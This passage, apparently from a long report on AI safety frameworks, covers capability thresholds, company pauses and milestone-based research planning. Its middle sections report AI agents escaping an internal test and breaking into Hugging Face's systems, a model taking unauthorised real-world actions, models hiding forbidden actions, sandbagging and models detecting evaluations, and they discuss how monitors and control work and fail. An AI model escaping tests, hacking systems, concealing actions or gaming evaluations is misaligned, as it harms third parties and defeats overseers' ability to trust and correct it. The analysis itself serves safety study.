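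Neither goal came with a good test. The intern was due within a year, though, so OpenAI had something to show early on and could decide what counted as an intern. Superalignment had no published milestone before its fourth year, so the team had not missed a deadline when OpenAI disbanded it, which made the decision easier to defend. Green and Taylor's model favours dividing a distant goal into stages, and OpenAI did this for automation but not for safety. It could have set a date for catching a certain share of deliberately misaligned models. Passing that test would not prove that superintelligence is safe, since a model can behave well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. It would still have been a better measure than the opinion of an undefined community.

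The goals also differed greatly in difficulty. Coding agents already existed in October 2025, whereas in 2023 nobody knew how to align a superintelligence or had one to test. Anthropic's agents ran their long safety experiment in April 2026, five months before OpenAI's target date for an AI research intern. This suggests that AI was reaching that level anyway and that OpenAI's target may have made little difference. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the goals from that of the November 2023 crisis, which led to Superalignment losing one of its leaders.

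Most of what is known about the computing power Superalignment received comes from people who had reason to be unhappy with OpenAI, while almost everything known about the automated research intern comes from OpenAI itself. This difference in sources may make the safety goal look worse than it was and the automation goal look better than it is.

A more informative case would be a safety goal that was easy to measure, due within a year, and backed by chips that managers could not reassign. If OpenAI abandoned that goal too, vague wording and weak ownership would no longer be good explanations, and commercial pressure would be the most likely remaining one.

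## What happened when models reached safety thresholds

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. It is meant to settle how the company will handle a dangerous model before a launch date can influence the decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Since May 2025, several models have come close enough to a threshold to test whether the companies follow their frameworks.

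### From a capability to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The procedure is the same for each:

1. Staff work out how a model could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They then describe what the model would have to be able to do, at two levels called High and Critical.
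2. They run automated tests and compare the scores with marks they chose beforehand. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way round the refusals.
3. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs a deeper study.
4. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified what they are.

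The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. The executives who want the launch therefore have the final say on safety, much as NASA managers did before the *Columbia* accident.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an earlier warning. The company sets *alert thresholds* below each critical level so that a model is unlikely to reach that level unnoticed between full assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff check how close it is to the critical level and plan a response, which may simply be to raise the alert threshold. The company requires a *safety case* only to release a model that has reached a critical level or to put it to high-risk internal use. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. The company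 can keep developing the model without one as long as it judges the security adequate.

Anthropic no longer specifies its tests or future safeguards in detail. Its current policy describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly at each threshold, for example that its AI will not sabotage its own safety research.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

All three companies have thresholds for AI R&D automation:

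| Developer | Threshold | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Log all critical development work and have AI check the logs; publish a risk report with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | Same effect as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" in 2024 | Stronger security |
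| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI leads to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Security level 3 and a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at similar cost | Security level 4 and a safety case |

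(The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. Higher levels protect a model against more capable thieves.)

OpenAI's Critical threshold is only a little beyond the company's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A system that matched a human researcher would not yet be superhuman, but it might not take long to become so. If OpenAI meets its target, it will soon need safeguards that its framework has not yet defined.

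In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a research note from the think tank Forethought, Davidson (2025) proposes a different measure, *software progress*, which includes better algorithms and data but not additional computing power. His danger threshold is AI that could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. He wants companies to watch for a doubling and pause when they see one, unless they already have strong protections. These include security against theft by states, monitoring that would catch an AI sabotaging its successors, and an outside body that must approve major decisions.

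Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, allows a comparison between his threshold and the companies' thresholds. A normal year is a 9-fold scale-up, so a year at double pace is an 81-fold scale-up. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress, so software has to progress at triple its normal pace. In general, an overall pace of *k* times normal requires software progress at 2*k* − 1 times normal.

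| Threshold | Overall pace | Software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's warning sign | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Davidson's danger threshold | 2 times | 3 times |
| Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" | 2 times | 3 times |
| OpenAI's Critical speed-up | 5 times | 9 times |

The comparison is rough because the baselines differ and computing and algorithms may not contribute equally. On these assumptions, though, Anthropic and Davidson put the danger at about the same pace, and the main difference is that Davidson would have companies pause well before reaching it. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 is a doubled overall pace, which would already meet Davidson's danger threshold, but the low end of METR's range would fall short of even the warning sign.

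OpenAI's speed-up threshold is much further off. If research ran at five times the normal pace for three months, OpenAI would make 15 months of progress before it could say that the speed-up had lasted. OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator and relies on the arrival of a superhuman research scientist for earlier warning, but it needs a good test to recognize one.

### Anthropic activates ASL-3

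Anthropic's earlier policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under the version in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model with the lower ASL-2 safeguards only if it was far enough from the thresholds for more dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 that month, it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore released the model with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, though it had not established that they were necessary.

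These safeguards include automatic filters that block dangerous answers, payments to outsiders who find ways round the filters, and tighter security for the model. Anthropic published its plans for them in October 2024, seven months before it needed them (Anthropic, 2026). This is good evidence that a threshold can help a company finish safety work on time, because Anthropic knew what it would have to build and could not release its next model as planned without it.

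Anthropic also changed its requirements over time. On 14 May 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, it decided that the security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the released model than by having an employee steal it. In October 2024, it had decided that an AI able to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer trigger ASL-3 automatically. It had also moved from testing every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

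The company that had to comply with the policy decided on all three of these changes, and each one made compliance easier. The changes may still all have been right, and the last one fits the evidence that deadlines can make people rush.

ASL-3 was also a fairly easy case, because Anthropic knew how to build the safeguards and could still sell the model. So it shows little about what a company would do if a threshold required it to stop.

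### The 2026 rewrite

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. By early 2026 the company was close to having to decide whether that commitment applied to automated AI research. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models of that strength.

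Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. The new version also dropped the lists of controls for future models, which Anthropic had found too rigid. The company now relies on safety goals that it grades itself and a risk report every three to six months. It must get an outside review if a model crosses the AI R&D threshold and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need. Crossing the threshold therefore leads to more scrutiny, but not necessarily to a pause.

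Anthropic's main reason for giving up the commitment is that total risk depends on every developer. If it stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. The argument is serious, and the race models support part of it. But Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen", so it acted in anticipation of a problem, just as it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have kept the commitment if that threshold had still been years away, though the timing doesn't show that the stated reason was insincere.

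Anthropic has since revised the wording of the AI R&D threshold twice, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision covers a case in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools restored it to normal. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, even though AI would be doubling the pace, because overall progress might continue at the same rate. That makes sense if the worry is a sudden take-off, but less so if the worry is that the company depends on AI it can't fully check, because it would depend on AI just as much in a year of ordinary progress.

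### Clauses about less careful rivals

All three frameworks let a developer consider what its competitors do. Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses the AI R&D threshold in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and it will delay until its own are at least as good. If even one close competitor has weak safeguards, neither promise applies. That is probably the most likely situation, since frontier companies are a few months apart. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing. If competitors' behaviour is a major reason for the decision to go ahead, its board and an independent trust must approve the risk report.

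OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. But it must confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

Google DeepMind has no similar duty to announce anything. It may consider a release less risky if equally capable models with few safeguards are already available, and it may judge its security adequate if it matches that of similar models. It does not list the availability of other models as a consideration for models that automate AI research. This is sensible, because a model that sabotaged Google's research would do the same damage whatever other companies had released.

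These clauses have a reasonable basis, since restricting a model achieves little if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one. Even Davidson, who wants companies to pause early, would let them break a speed limit to avoid falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". But a company under pressure has to judge how careful its rivals are, usually without seeing their internal safeguards. If every company may match the weakest safeguards among its rivals, those become the standard for all of them. OpenAI's rule is better because it keeps the company above that level and makes the decision public, though "more protective" could still mean only slightly more.

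### OpenAI's two restrictions in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks.

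No threshold triggered this response. OpenAI had rated its newest model High for cybersecurity, and some experts thought the incident showed that the rating was too low. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The definition of Critical left room for either rating, because a model can meet it in two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, which a single break-in doesn't establish. The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction, which is closer to what happened.

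The second restriction did come from a threshold. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests of Astra, an unreleased model, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and extended monitoring to all agents that used the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack.

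This response was weaker than the framework appears to require. At Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but some Astra training continued under the new controls. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating, or that the new controls were the required safeguards. The framework can't settle this, and *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes it for never defining what would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting it on 18 August.

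OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a probable breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for more evidence that its models were aligned.

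On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Only 27 days had passed since OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the rating. That may have been enough time, since the company had started tightening security in July. But OpenAI chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient itself, and it also wanted to sell the model.

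The threshold's effect is also hard to separate from that of the attack three weeks earlier, without which OpenAI might have been less cautious about Astra. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks that summer after incidents of its own. No threshold triggered that pause either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Thresholds are supposed to provide that pacing, but the two broadest pauses of the summer came after something had gone wrong.

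### Where Astra's computing went

OpenAI published figures on how the August restriction changed its use of computing. In the week after 7 August, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the rise offset about 85% of the fall.

If Astra's computing before the restriction was 100 units, it fell by 59.2 units, and 85% of that, or 50.3 units, went to other models. This increased the other models' computing by 17.2%, so before then they had been using about 293 units (50.3 / 0.172).

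| | Before 7 August | The week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 | +50 |
| Total | 393 | 384 | −9 |

The other models had therefore been using about 2.9 times as much computing as Astra, and the total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that this happened inside a company that wanted the restriction to work.

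Whether this was a failure depends on what the threshold was for. If the danger is that Astra might attack other computers, the company should move work to less capable models. If the danger is that AI research is going too fast, the restriction achieved much less, because a threshold that applies to one model leaves the company's staff and chips free to speed up work on others.

The 2% figure probably understates the effect on progress. OpenAI presumably used Astra because it was more useful than other models. If a unit of computing on those models advanced research only half as much, the same changes would have cut total progress by about 14%. The data also cover only one week and some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning. Most of the Astra-class reinforcement learning in the weeks before 7 August had gone to testing safety and security improvements, so some of the work that stopped may have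 been safety work, although OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects to the secure systems first.

For AI R&D automation, a threshold based on the whole company's rate of progress would avoid much of this problem. Anthropic's doubling threshold and Google DeepMind's acceleration level are both based on this rate. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from several models working together within a company's research process, so restricting any one model might have little effect.

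### When a model suspects a test

Safety thresholds depend on reliable tests, and models increasingly recognise when someone may be testing them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

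This leaves very little evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, though it does not mean that the model behaved well only because it suspected one. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials, see no harmful behaviour, and find signs of suspicion in all but 40. If all the trials count, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful behaviour is below about 0.3%, but if only those 40 count, the rate could be as high as about 7%. Even those 40 may be misleading, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

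The suspicion can also be dangerous when it is wrong. During a cybersecurity test by the same institute, another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions in the real world. In Anthropic's account, which Nolan relays, the model kept treating its environment as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet. More realistic tests might therefore help in one way but cause harm if models learn to treat real situations as probable tests.

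Capability tests have a related weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly on them. OpenAI calls this *sandbagging* and says it would respond by assuming the highest ability the model might plausibly have. It also treats any test result as a minimum estimate of a model's ability, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

Companies therefore often cannot say whether a model has crossed a threshold, and their response depends on where the burden of proof lies. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both strengthened safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. In February 2026, Anthropic also could not confidently rule out a dangerous level of capability in automated AI research, but it decided that the model was below the threshold. In the first two cases, the companies knew roughly what protections to add. Safeguards for automated research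 are less well understood and could cost far more, which may make companies more likely to continue when in doubt. Three cases are too few to establish this, but a policy could guard against it by stating in advance how much doubt requires action.

Google DeepMind suggests a partial solution to the problem for AI research. A company can track how much AI speeds up its own work, which a model can't easily disguise by failing a test. Outsiders would need access to the company's records to do the same. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of DeepMind's policy, likewise finds that the policy relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

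### Changed conduct and changed risk

Thresholds have changed what companies do. Anthropic built its filters before it needed them, and OpenAI moved more than half of Astra's computing elsewhere within a week of an uncertain test result. Neither company has published a measurement showing that these actions reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Such a measurement would be difficult because catastrophes are rare, so a month without one is weak evidence that the risk fell.

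As a more modest option, a company such as OpenAI, whose monitors produce alerts, could publish the number of serious alerts per thousand hours of agent work, before and after it adds a safeguard. It would also have to report how many planted violations the monitors catch, since alerts could fall because the agents behave better or because they hide violations better. An outside tester could plant the violations without telling the staff who run the monitors.

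OpenAI released Astra with more protection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers let it use tools. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is much better at finding and exploiting security flaws. The safeguards improved, but the model also became more dangerous, so the overall risk could have risen or fallen.

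## How safety researchers plan around expected milestones

Safety researchers often plan backwards. They choose the milestone by which a method must work, estimate when that milestone will arrive, and subtract the time it takes to develop the method and get people using it to find the latest date they can start. Suppose a company expects AI to run research projects unsupervised by January 2029. If a monitoring system needs 18 months of research and another six months of testing and installation, the team has to begin by January 2027. A team that allowed time only for the research would start in July 2027 and finish six months late.

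When the latest start date has already passed, the team can build something simpler, find a way to work faster, or ask the company to delay the milestone. Most published plans involve the first two.

### Three plans and their milestones

Three plans show how safety researchers prepare for expected milestones. *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024) and *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) give their writers' personal opinions. Bowman led a safety research group at Anthropic, and Hobbhahn worked at Apollo Research, a safety organisation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach.

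| Plan | Milestone | Expected date | What should be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman | AI that can replace people in every remote job, including AI research | Probably before 2030 | Alignment good enough to get useful work from the AI; safeguards that hold even if it tries to do harm; security against all but the most sophisticated state-level attacks |
| Hobbhahn | AI that can replace a top researcher at an AI company | 2027 | Security of a similar standard; a way to stop the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research from successfully scheming (secretly working against its developers) |
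| Shah and colleagues | AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Plausibly by 2030 | Safeguards that a developer can quickly add to its existing training and monitoring |

Bowman divides his plan into three chapters. The first, preparation, lasts until the milestone. In the second, which he calls "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", AI is roughly as capable as people and does much of the safety research. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman. He lists no tasks for that chapter, because by then a company would be unlikely to recover from a major error and AI would do any remaining research better than people.

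The hardest task therefore falls in the second chapter. Before that chapter ends, Anthropic would need to have "fully, perfectly" solved the core problems of alignment, or a related problem that is almost as difficult. Yet Bowman warns that the chapter could end abruptly if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. Nobody can plan backward from such an unpredictable deadline, so he wants people to prepare for the third chapter earlier than seems natural.

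His rule for safety tests is easier to follow. When models reach one of Anthropic's safety levels, the tests for the next level should already exist. Good tests take many attempts to get right, so researchers should start while the work still seems premature. This rule needs no forecast, but the time between levels can vary. If AI progress doubled in speed, the team would have half as long to build each set of tests.

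The checklist is now partly out of date, since Anthropic has dropped both its fixed lists of safeguards for future levels and the commitment to pause that Bowman wanted it to prepare for. Bowman's first task, which is less dated, is to keep Anthropic close to the frontier, subject to its safety rules, because safety researchers need access to the best models. Any developer can make this argument, as with Pachocki's case for training smarter models quickly.

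### A plan for a company that won't wait

Hobbhahn imagines a company that fully expects AGI by 2027 and will follow his plan, but will not accept a delay of more than three months. He also assumes no scientific breakthroughs in alignment and no major international treaties. He thinks anyone who gives such a short timeline more than about a 10% chance should want a plan for it, even if they doubt the date. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* similarly assumes a median date of 2027 without arguing for it.

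His first priority is to keep models' chain of thought readable and true to what the models are doing. He would accept doubling the cost of ordinary use for this, and up to five times the cost where the stakes are high. He would make monitoring the main defence if the reasoning stays readable. Otherwise he would rely mainly on *control*, which means assuming that the model is scheming and restricting it so that it can't succeed. Developers now report that their models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, so the control plan he wrote in advance is becoming more important.

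Planning backwards has its clearest effect on security. Hobbhahn thinks some of the protections a company will need when it automates its research take a few years to develop, so work on them has to start early, even if they don't feel necessary yet. He doubts a company could put all the strongest recommended protections in place within two or three years, and wants it to prioritize the most important ones.

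The plan makes room for these priorities by devoting fewer resources to fundamental research. Hobbhahn wants work on interpretability and on supervising very capable AI to continue, but considers it too risky to rely on solving the fundamentals first.

In the comments on *What’s the short timeline plan?*, one reader pointed out that a plan which assumes governments won't act leaves out anything that might persuade them to, such as explaining the risks to senior policymakers. Another disputed Hobbhahn's claim that leaving out any part of the first layer would very likely be catastrophic, arguing that a company that could read and monitor its model's reasoning might be fine without a second line of defence. Hobbhahn accepted this and said that skipping a step would take more risk than he considers acceptable. This makes planning easier, because if each step only lowers the risk, a team that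 can't finish them all can do the most valuable ones first instead of giving up.

Some plans continue past the first dangerous milestone. In July 2026, *Introducing Plan A* described a preferred future year by year until 2040, with over a dozen supplements on how to achieve it. Its authors hope people will use the plan as a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals.

### Safeguards for any date

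Shah and colleagues review forecasts that range over many decades and decline to pick one. They want an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that a developer can apply whenever they become necessary. They try to keep the time between starting and finishing short, so that AGI arriving early disrupts the plan less, whereas Hobbhahn tries to start early enough.

Planning around expected milestones depends on seeing problems coming. Researchers who plan this way assume that capabilities won't jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They therefore postpone work on superintelligence and on AI whose goals change as it learns, expecting to learn more before either becomes a threat. But if AI speeds up research, computing power and research effort could grow very quickly, and years of progress could take months without violating the assumption, which doesn't limit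 how fast progress happens in calendar time.

Shah and colleagues' focus on quick safeguards also leaves out slower research, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI or explaining why deep learning works. They consider this research worth funding because it could provide greater safety, but they don't want a frontier developer's main plan to depend on it.

### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

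Interpretability is a good test of these ideas because Anthropic set both a long-term goal and a date for it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that the company aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He expected a mature version, something like a brain scan for AI, to take five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

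On those figures, the brain scan could arrive at least three years too late. Amodei wanted more researchers to join the field. He also argued that restricting chip exports to China could give democracies a one- or two-year lead, and that they could use part of it for interpretability. A two-year lead would not close a three-year gap, so the plan also depended on research speeding up or powerful AI arriving later.

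On 3 December 2026 the interpretability team announced a change of priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had mainly worked on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science, including on how models generalise from their training.

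One reason Lindsey gives for the change is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Another is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to inspect their internal activity directly.

Both reasons concern problems the team already has, not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. They are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that an expected date can redirect research. Timing still matters, because a full explanation of models would be most useful before their written reasoning becomes unreliable, which has already started to happen. But the team had found full explanation very difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were making progress, so it might have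 switched to those tools even without a deadline.

Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's change from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on the "critical path to AGI going well", with experiments to measure progress. Two of the best-placed teams have moved away from seeking full explanations within about a year of each other.

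That could be a mistake if full explanation is easier than they think. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises findings from Goodfire, an interpretability company, that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In one test, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations made a model's predictions only 2.9% worse by the standard training measure. Most neurons also seemed to have a single role. These results are a reason for someone to keep working on full explanation, although nobody outside the frontier companies knows whether they hold for those companies' private model designs, and understanding single neurons is a long way from understanding a whole model.

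### Did Anthropic meet its dated safety goals?

Amodei's goal for 2027 is hard to assess. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and he did not say how to count "most model problems". Lindsey's team says its tools underlie monitors that Anthropic uses in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That falls short of the goal on a natural reading, and little more than a year remains at most.

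On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding *jailbreaks*, which are ways to get dangerous answers past a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method had to find at least as much as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would meet the deadline. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September.

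Anthropic's goal had a measurable standard and a deadline less than a year away, both of which OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked. It was also far easier, because Anthropic already had a technical approach that it expected to work. Anthropic graded the result itself. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the outsiders' results in the comparison came from tests of Anthropic's biological weapons safeguards.

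One success is little evidence about the rest of Anthropic's goals. The company moves a goal to this archive when it has completed or "meaningfully modified" it, and keeps a record of the changes on its roadmap. Outsiders should therefore check both whether Anthropic met the date and whether the goal became easier beforehand.

### Choosing between one year and four

A team that doesn't know when a milestone will arrive has to compare projects of different lengths. Suppose a one-year project is worth 1 point and a four-year project is worth 3, but each counts only if the team finishes before the milestone. A project's expected value is its points multiplied by the chance that the milestone arrives after the project ends.

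| Milestone arrives in year 1 | In years 2–4 | Later | One-year project | Four-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the four-year project is slightly better, but the one-year project would be better if the chance of a late arrival fell from 30% to below about 27%. Few forecasters could justify an estimate of 30% over one of 27%, so this comparison doesn't settle which project a team should choose.

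In the third row, the chance that the milestone arrives in the first year has doubled, yet the long project now has a bigger advantage. A very early arrival ruins both projects, so it gives the team little reason to prefer the short one. An arrival in years 2–4 counts against the long project, because the short one would already have finished. In this example, the four-year project is the better choice if, after a first year without the milestone, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that the next three years also pass without it.

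The team could also do both projects. Suppose that, in the first row, the milestone has a 25% chance of taking more than five years. Doing the short project first is then worth 0.80 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.55 points, compared with 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15 for doing the long one first. Short first is better because a one-year delay lowers the long project's expected value only from 0.90 to 0.75, while a four-year delay lowers the short project's from 0.80 to 0.25.

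Doing the one-year project first is good advice for one year but can be bad advice if a team follows it for ten. By the next year, someone will probably have thought of another useful one-year project, and by the same calculation it may be better to do that first too. A team could make a sensible choice every year and never begin the four-year project. To prevent this, a manager could assign a few people to slow research without reconsidering the decision every year.

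### Does milestone planning starve slow research?

Defenders of milestone planning can argue that it reveals urgent needs. When Bowman listed everything that had to exist, he concluded that the most urgent thing Anthropic could not provide itself was a widely trusted outside organisation to judge its safety cases. Hobbhahn's early start on security came from a similar exercise. With few safety researchers and little time, it also helps to know which work can wait.

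Critics can reply that slow research nearly always looks as if it can wait. Hobbhahn wants it to continue, as do Shah and colleagues, but neither plan reserves people or money for it. Leaving it to others works if universities or charities fund the slow research while companies do the urgent work, but not if they all decide that slow research can wait.

Slow projects can be worth more if they deliver useful results before they finish. If half of the four-year project's value were available after two years, and the milestone had a 60% chance of arriving later than that, the project's value in the first row would rise from 0.90 to 1.35. *PIRAMID progress and plans* describes a fundamental research group that sets targets for the next 6 to 12 months and expects to revise some of its bets. Such targets can show whether the research is progressing, but not whether it will be useful in time.

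Unfinished work may still have some value if AI can take over the research. Hobbhahn wonders whether safety researchers should spend their time writing 100 project proposals for AI to carry out. If an unfinished four-year project were worth half a point, the four-year project's value in the second row would rise from 0.60 to 1.00, ahead of the one-year project. The case for abandoning slow research therefore depends partly on whether unfinished work is worthless when the milestone arrives early.

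### Shared assumptions

The three plans could also fail together. Hobbhahn assumes that AGI will use much the same design as current models. Shah and colleagues assume that AI will keep improving through more computing power, more data and better algorithms within the current approach. If progress stalled, their plan would do little harm, because the dangers they worry about would recede. If a new approach replaced the current one, they say many of their plans would no longer be appropriate.

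Using several safeguards helps only if they fail in different cases. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. If they miss the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing. Hobbhahn lists this as a weakness of his own plan, which combines many defences without evidence that they cover each other's failures.

Shah and colleagues reply that no rival approach shows comparable promise and that any new one would have to catch up with years of investment and expertise. They also argue that nobody can design effective safeguards without some idea of how AI will be built. These are good reasons to spend most of the money on the current approach but weaker reasons to spend all of it there, since a small amount of research on other approaches would cost little and would help if one of them succeeded instead.

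### Leaving alignment research to AI

Under all three plans, AI would do much of the later safety research. This may be unavoidable, because people working at their present speed could not keep up if AI greatly accelerated the development of new models. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates in the near future, since both involve tasks such as running experiments and preparing data. They find the longer term hard to predict.

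Speeding up safety research and AI development equally doesn't help safety research catch up. If safety research is three years behind and both go ten times as fast, the backlog takes about four months to clear, but new models also arrive ten times as fast. Boards, regulators and outside testers probably still take as long as before to make decisions.

The plans also differ on how trustworthy the AI must be before it starts this work. Hobbhahn's minimum is that it does not scheme successfully, which a company could achieve by controlling an untrustworthy model. Shah and colleagues think control can prevent severe harm but can't ensure good alignment research. A misaligned model might sabotage its work in ways that are hard to detect, or not try its best. If they are right, a company that meets Hobbhahn's minimum could use its AI fairly safely and still learn too little to align the next one.

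How much this matters depends on whether people can check the research. Anthropic's Claude agents had a clear score to improve, but many important alignment problems have no such score. A plan that works backward from a milestone should therefore allow time to develop ways of checking AI's research before the company expects to depend on it.

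## Should developers coordinate by milestone?

A company that slows down alone may just lose its lead to a rival. Several developers could instead agree in advance to all slow down once any one of them reaches a stated level of capability. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI policy, popularised the term *if-then commitment* for this kind of promise: if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, its developer will delay it unless certain safeguards are in place. Companies' safety frameworks already contain such promises about their own models. Under a shared trigger, every company would have to act on its promise when any one company's model reached the capability.

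### How a shared trigger would work

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and pauses work on similar models.
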